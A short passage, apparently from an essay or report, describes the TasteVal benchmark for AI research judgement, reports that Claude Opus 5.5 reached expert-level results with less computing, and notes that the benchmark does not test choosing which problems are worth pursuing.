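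Something similar is possible for parts of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a research problem and lets it design experiments, which a separate AI program carries out. The score depends on how good the final result is and how much computing it took, not on whether experts liked the plan. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result. The margin of error on this advantage is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times, but even the low end favors the model. But TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on, which was a large part of what the safety researchers had to judge.
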